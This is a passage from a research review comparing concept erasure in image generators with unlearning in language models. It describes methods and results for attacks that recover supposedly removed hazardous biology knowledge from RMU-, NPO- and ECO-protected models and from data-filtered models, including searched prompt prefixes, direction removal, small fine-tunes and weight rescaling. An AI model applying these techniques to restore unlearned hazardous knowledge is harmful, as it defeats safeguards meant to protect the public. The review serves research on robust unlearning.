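Dividing each rate after erasure by the unedited model's rate gives a fairer comparison. TEA left 1% of the original rate on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 18% on version 3.5. DES, the other encoder edit tested, left 1% and 58%. By this measure, both edits were weaker on the newer model, even though the prompts were less suited to it.

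The choice of detector can distort results in the other direction. When Farashah and colleagues moved TEA's encoders from Stable Diffusion 3.5 to FLUX, the average attack rate fell from 66.24% to 24.51%. Many of the pictures still counted as successes showed clothed people with bare shoulders or midriffs. A second classifier, LlavaGuard, assesses whether the whole picture is unsafe instead of looking for body parts. On MMA-Diffusion prompts, the standard detector flagged 67.9% of the unedited model's pictures, while LlavaGuard flagged 11.5%. After TEA, these rates fell to 12.2% and 0.3%. The percentages that Jiang and colleagues report for FLUX come from the same kind of body-part detector, so they may also be too high.

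Whether Ring-A-Bell transfers badly to FLUX depends on the test. Jiang and colleagues found that its prompts succeeded against unedited FLUX in 40% of attempts, while Farashah and colleagues found 72% and Lee and colleagues 88%. Some of Farashah and colleagues' prompts were ordinary sentences naming the concept, which T5 can process easily.

Attacks that don't depend on CLIP suggest that the newer designs offer no general protection. Rewritten prompts bypassed the edits in erased FLUX models, and TINA+ recovered parachutes from an erased version of PixArt, which also uses T5 but keeps separate cross-attention layers. So the low success rates of older prompt searches on these models are weak evidence that the edits are stronger.

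Findings about location within the denoiser are harder to apply to FLUX. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the comparison between ESD-x and ESD-u depended on a clear boundary between cross-attention and the other layers. For FLUX, papers don't even label the versions of ESD consistently. Jiang and colleagues list two versions as ESD-1 and ESD-3, after their guidance strengths of 1 and 3, while Fan and colleagues list the same attack rates under the names ESD-x and ESD-u. The difference in attack rates between the two versions could therefore come from the strength of the edit, its location or both.

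## Prompt filters and weight edits in language models

Developers also try to remove private data, copyrighted text or hazardous knowledge from language models, a process called unlearning. A language model looks up an embedding for each token of a text, passes the embeddings through a stack of transformer layers and predicts the next token. A developer can intervene at four levels, each with a rough counterpart in an image generator.

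| Language model | Image generator |
|---|---|
| An instruction in the prompt, or a filter on prompts or answers | Negative prompt, prompt filter, output filter |
| Noise added to the prompt's embeddings | Edit to the text encoder |
| Edit to chosen layers | Edit to the cross-attention projections or other denoiser weights |
| Training on filtered text | Training on filtered images |

*K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in AI agents, classifies the first two levels as inference-time methods. These methods preserve a model's general abilities but may leave the unwanted knowledge intact.

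### Instructions and filters

In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) tested the simplest method, telling Llama 2 before each question to answer as if it had never known the Harry Potter books. GPT-4 then rated the answers to 300 questions from 0 to 5 for familiarity with the books. The instruction halved the 7-billion-parameter model's score, but 20 steps of fine-tuning lowered it further. Larger models followed the instruction better. With the instruction alone, the 13-billion-parameter model scored lower than the smaller model did after fine-tuning.

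The instruction also affected unrelated tasks. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 57.7% to 18.9%, while 120 steps of fine-tuning lowered it only to 55.7%.

On TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, telling the model to forget some of them didn't change its answers, but filtering the answers worked well. Searching for the authors' names blocked 92–100% of the answers that the model should have withheld and none of the others. Llama 2 was a worse filter. In one test it blocked 99.5% of the unwanted answers but let through correct answers to only 9.9% of the permitted questions.

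Thaker and colleagues assumed that users would ask ordinary questions and not try to get around the filter. Their test of the name search is therefore similar to testing an image edit with prompts that contain the word "church". It doesn't measure what happens when someone describes an author without naming them.

Instructions are much less useful in image generators. In *Why Instruction-Based Unlearning Fails in Diffusion Models?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (April 2026) prompted Stable Diffusion to forget a concept and then to draw it. They compared the prompt's CLIP embedding with that of a plain description of the concept. Across ten concepts, the instruction lowered the cosine similarity by only 0.045 on average. The concept words dominate the embedding, since deleting the concept's name from the prompt lowered the similarity by 0.241, while deleting words such as "forget" changed it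 by only 0.027.

The pictures hardly changed either, with their average CLIP similarity to the concept falling by less than 0.001. The denoiser attended to the instruction words, but the concept words' share of its cross-attention fell by only about 0.004.

The test prompt contradicts itself by asking for a picture of the thing the model is supposed to forget. Zhang and colleagues therefore also prompted SDXL for a picture without Van Gogh's style. The samples still showed the style, but they give no success rates for this version. Their conclusion covers CLIP-style encoders and may not extend to models that also use T5.

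A negative prompt works better because it doesn't require the text encoder to understand "forget" or "without".

### Noise in the prompt's embeddings

*Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces ECO, a method that combines a prompt filter with a change to the embeddings. A small classifier is trained to estimate the probability that a prompt concerns the unwanted topic. If the probability exceeds a threshold, ECO changes the first number in each token's embedding and passes the corrupted prompt to the unmodified language model. All other prompts go through unchanged.

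The developer could simply return a refusal, but a model that had never learned the topic would guess. ECO therefore adjusts the strength of the noise, $\sigma$, to imitate such a model:

$$\sigma_{k+1}=\sigma_k-\eta\,\frac{d(\sigma_k+\mu)-d(\sigma_k-\mu)}{2\mu}$$

$d$ is the gap between the model's score and the score expected from a model without the knowledge, $\mu$ is a small test change in strength, and $\eta$ is the step size. Suppose the current strength is 1.0, and the gap is 0.24 at 0.9 and 0.20 at 1.1. The slope is −0.2, so with $\eta=1$ the strength rises to 1.2. The search requires only the model's scores, not its gradients.

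Liu and colleagues tested ECO on Zephyr-7B with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They also tried to remove knowledge of law while preserving knowledge of jurisprudence, a closely related subject. Guessing would get 25% of the answers right. They compared ECO with RMU, which edits weights.

| Method | Hazardous biology | General knowledge | Law (to forget) | Jurisprudence (to keep) |
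|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 64.2% | 58.9% | 45.0% | 74.1% |
| Instruction | 63.2% | 57.8% | 41.1% | 66.7% |
| RMU | 29.7% | 57.5% | 27.8% | 37.0% |
| ECO | 24.7% | 58.9% | 24.5% | 74.1% |

The same noise strength also worked on 100 models with 0.5 to 236 billion parameters. ECO is precise because its classifier rarely mistakes a permitted prompt for an unwanted one. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) argue in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that ECO is really a safety filter, because it removes no knowledge from the language model. An attacker only has to get a prompt past the classifier, and someone who runs the model on their own machine can remove the classifier. An image generator with an edited text encoder has a similar weakness.

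### Edits to chosen layers

RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, trains a few of the lower layers. Its loss is

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\lVert h_\theta(t)-c\,u\rVert^2\right]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\left[\lVert h_\theta(t)-h_{\theta^*}(t)\rVert^2\right]$$

where $h_\theta(t)$ is the edited model's internal vector for token $t$, $h_{\theta^*}(t)$ is the original model's, $u$ is a fixed random direction and $c$ sets its length. On hazardous text, the model learns to produce the same meaningless vector for every token. On other text, it learns to produce what it did before. HiRM-R, described earlier, similarly gives CLIP's output a random target.

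Łucki and colleagues attacked RMU and NPO, a more stable relative of gradient ascent. For comparison, they also attacked DPO, which trained the model to refuse hazardous questions without trying to remove its knowledge. The table gives accuracy on hazardous biology questions. The unedited Zephyr-7B scored 64.4%.

| Attack | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Text found by search, placed before the question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
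| Removing one direction from the internal vectors at each layer | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Removing a small set of weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Fine-tuning on 5 hazardous examples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Fine-tuning on 10 examples without the hazardous knowledge | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |

The last row is the clearest evidence that the knowledge survived, because ten unrelated examples could not have retaught it. This result also resembles how golf balls returned in the ESD-u model after training on other subjects. RMU was easier to reverse than refusal training in every row. NPO was the hardest to reverse, but it lowered accuracy on general knowledge from 58.1% to 52.1%.

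Łucki and colleagues describe RMU as highly sensitive to keywords. Once it detects a hazardous concept, it distorts the internal vectors for all the tokens that follow. The text found by the search was meant to stop the model from recognising the topic. So although RMU edits the weights, it works like an input filter, as Pham and colleagues suspected of erased image models. However, the text restored multiple-choice answers more reliably than it restored normal conversation. The search also used six questions from the benchmark, so an attacker without them might do worse.

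### Testing whether the facts remain

When a concept returns after retraining, the retraining examples may have taught it again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by using facts that reveal nothing about one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They divided the facts into five groups and made Llama 3 8B unlearn them all. They then retrained it on four groups and tested it on the fifth.

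For facts learned during the model's original training, the unlearned model's accuracy on the fifth group returned to at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. This held for RMU, gradient ascent with a term to preserve other knowledge, and training on wrong answers. The ratio overstates the recovery because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60% and the unlearned one 53%, the ratio would be 88%, but the unlearned model would have recovered only 80% of the accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing, which would still mean that most of the knowledge had remained.

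Deeb and Roger also ran a control that the image studies lack. They invented people with random birthdays, then took a model that had never seen these people and trained it on four of the five groups. It scored at most 31.2% on the fifth, close to guessing, so the training taught it almost nothing about the birthdays in that group.

The main exception to this result also came from the birthdays. When a model learned them through fine-tuning and then unlearned them, the recovery ratio was below 35% for two of the three methods but stayed high for the third, RMU. Facts added late may be easier to remove, so tests that use such facts can make unlearning look more effective than it is.

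Another of their experiments shows that an edit to one part of a model can hide a fact stored in another. They taught the model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by training only the second half, so the facts were certainly still in the first half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, but retraining on other birthdays soon raised it to 83%.

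### Finding a fact and choosing where to edit

That result suggests that a developer should find where a model stores a fact and edit it there. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this idea on 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They used causal tracing, the method later applied to image generators, to estimate which layers carried each fact. They then used an editing method called ROME to replace each fact with a false one, editing one layer at a time.

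They scored each edit by how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

$$\text{score}=\frac{p_{\text{after}}-p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the new answer. If an edit raises it from 0.10 to 0.91, the score is 0.81 / 0.90 = 0.90.

The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in the scores, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Some layers were therefore better to edit than others, but tracing did not identify them. In further tests, which included erasing facts and used other editing methods, tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

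Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers can supply a fact, so an edit in one can override what the others contribute. Their score measures whether the model gives the new answer, not whether someone can still recover the old one. Tracing could therefore help remove a fact even if it doesn't help change an answer. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) proposed locating the mechanism behind a fact to make unlearning robust.

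Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, tested removing facts from models in which they knew where the facts were stored. They trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on personal details, such as phone numbers, of 1,200 fictional people from an existing collection. They divided the people into six groups and let training on each group change only its own randomly chosen 5% of the weights used for this purpose.

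Current unlearning methods suppressed the answers but mostly changed the wrong weights, and attacks brought the details back. When Boglioni and colleagues restricted a simple gradient-based method to the right weights, it erased the details and resisted the attacks. This is the best evidence that editing the right location can make erasure robust, but it shows only what is possible when that location is known. Ordinary training doesn't confine facts to separate sets of weights. The details were also added late, which may make them easier to remove, as the birthdays were.

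Other recent studies compare whole layers:

- *KUDA* (2026) reports better results from editing layers whose feed-forward parts, which process each token separately, had a large causal effect on the model's recall of facts. This disagrees with Hase and colleagues, although the two studies used different editing methods and measures of success.
- *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) used TOFU facts and a forgetting score on which lower is better. The score fell from 5.80 to 2.35 when the method edited one late layer, and to 1.30 with eight mostly middle and late layers. Editing twelve layers, including early ones, gave 1.28 but did slightly more damage to other answers.
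- *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) also found on TOFU that acting on earlier layers made unlearning worse.

Developers can avoid searching for where a model stores unwanted knowledge by choosing the location before training. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), unwanted examples update only a designated set of weights during training. The model also trains on ordinary text with those weights switched off, so the developer can later set them to zero. Moving knowledge after training is harder. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tried to shift it into removable parts of a finished model. A measure of the knowledge left in the original parts was 68.4% after restricting which weights the unwanted examples could change, and still 64.3% with the full method.

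### Training on filtered text

Filtering the training data prevents the model from learning the material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which was about 8% of the main collection. A milder version used a classifier to restore some harmless documents in the last phase of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training, and the models' general abilities did not measurably decline.

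The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text about the missing topic, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that edits weights to scramble a model's processing of a topic.

The filtered models come close to the control proposed earlier for image generators, a model trained from the start without the concept. If weight edits had removed the knowledge, the edited models should have taken about as long to relearn it as the filtered models took to learn it. They relearned it far faster, so most of the knowledge had probably remained.

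Later studies extend the result. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual medical tokens from the training data, which harmed other abilities less than removing whole documents. Filtering made learning about medicine take 7,000 times as much computation for their largest models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that removing viral proteins from the training data of models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters also had stronger effects in larger models.

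*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with gradient ascent on medical text during training. To make a 1-billion-parameter model match an unfiltered one, an attacker then needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical text as with filtering alone.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, October 2026) challenged the interpretation of *Deep Ignorance*. A model's weights can be rescaled without changing its outputs, but the scaling affects how fast it learns. For example, if the output depends only on the product of two weights, the pairs (2, 3) and (1, 6) both give 6. But one small training step changes the product in proportion to the sum of the squared weights, which is 13 for the first pair and 37 for the second, so the second pair learns almost three times as fast.

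Rosati and colleagues rescaled the *Deep Ignorance* models without changing their answers and trained them on questions about the missing topic. The table shows accuracy after 293 training steps.

| Model | Questions used in training | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |

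Rescaling removed the filtered model's apparent resistance on the training questions, so the speed of relearning depends on more than what a model knows. This also weakens the argument that fast recovery proves an image generator kept a concept. But the results don't fully support the paper's suggestion that filtering may offer little or no resistance. On new questions, the rescaled filtered model was still six points behind the unfiltered one, although three runs per model are too few to be sure of that gap. The experiment also ran for far fewer than the 10,000 steps used in *Deep Ignorance*.

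Filtering worked less well in the image experiments by Friedrich and colleagues. Even their cleanest model produced some unsafe pictures, and it produced more after further training on safe ones. Further training on Wikipedia text had no such effect on the filtered language models. The difference is probably because a model can combine familiar visual parts into a new violent scene but can't work out an arbitrary fact from unrelated ones. A church is probably harder to reconstruct than a violent scene but easier than an arbitrary fact.

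Filtering also can't stop a model from using information in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but an attack that combined such passages with fine-tuning succeeded against all of the models. Someone who supplies the passage already has the information, just as someone who inverts a photograph of a church already has the picture.

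### Where the analogy breaks down

In a language model, the same layers process the prompt and generate the answer. There is no separate text encoder that an attacker could replace with a public one, such as CLIP, to undo an edit. To reverse RMU exactly, they would need the original weights of the edited layers.

A language model that accepts only text also has a single entry point, and every prompt passes through every layer. It has no equivalent of starting from a picture with an empty prompt. A paraphrase that gets past RMU has gone through the edited layers, as the original question did. So if some edits resist prompts better than others, the reason can't be that some prompts avoid the edited layers.

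Location matters more if the attacker can change the vectors inside the model. Vectors altered after an edited layer never pass through it, much like text vectors inserted after an image generator's encoder. O'Brien and colleagues tested such attacks at five depths. The attacks were surprisingly effective against the filtered models on multiple-choice questions, but not when the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suspect that the models had learned general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions.

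A language model's input and output are both text, so a developer can search both for an author's name. An output filter for churches in a text-to-image model has to recognise them in pictures, which a word list cannot do. Each token a language model generates also becomes part of the input for the next one. If a model edited with RMU generates a word that triggers the edit, the edit can disrupt the rest of the answer. Stable Diffusion's text encoder processes the prompt only once and does not receive the image as it is generated.
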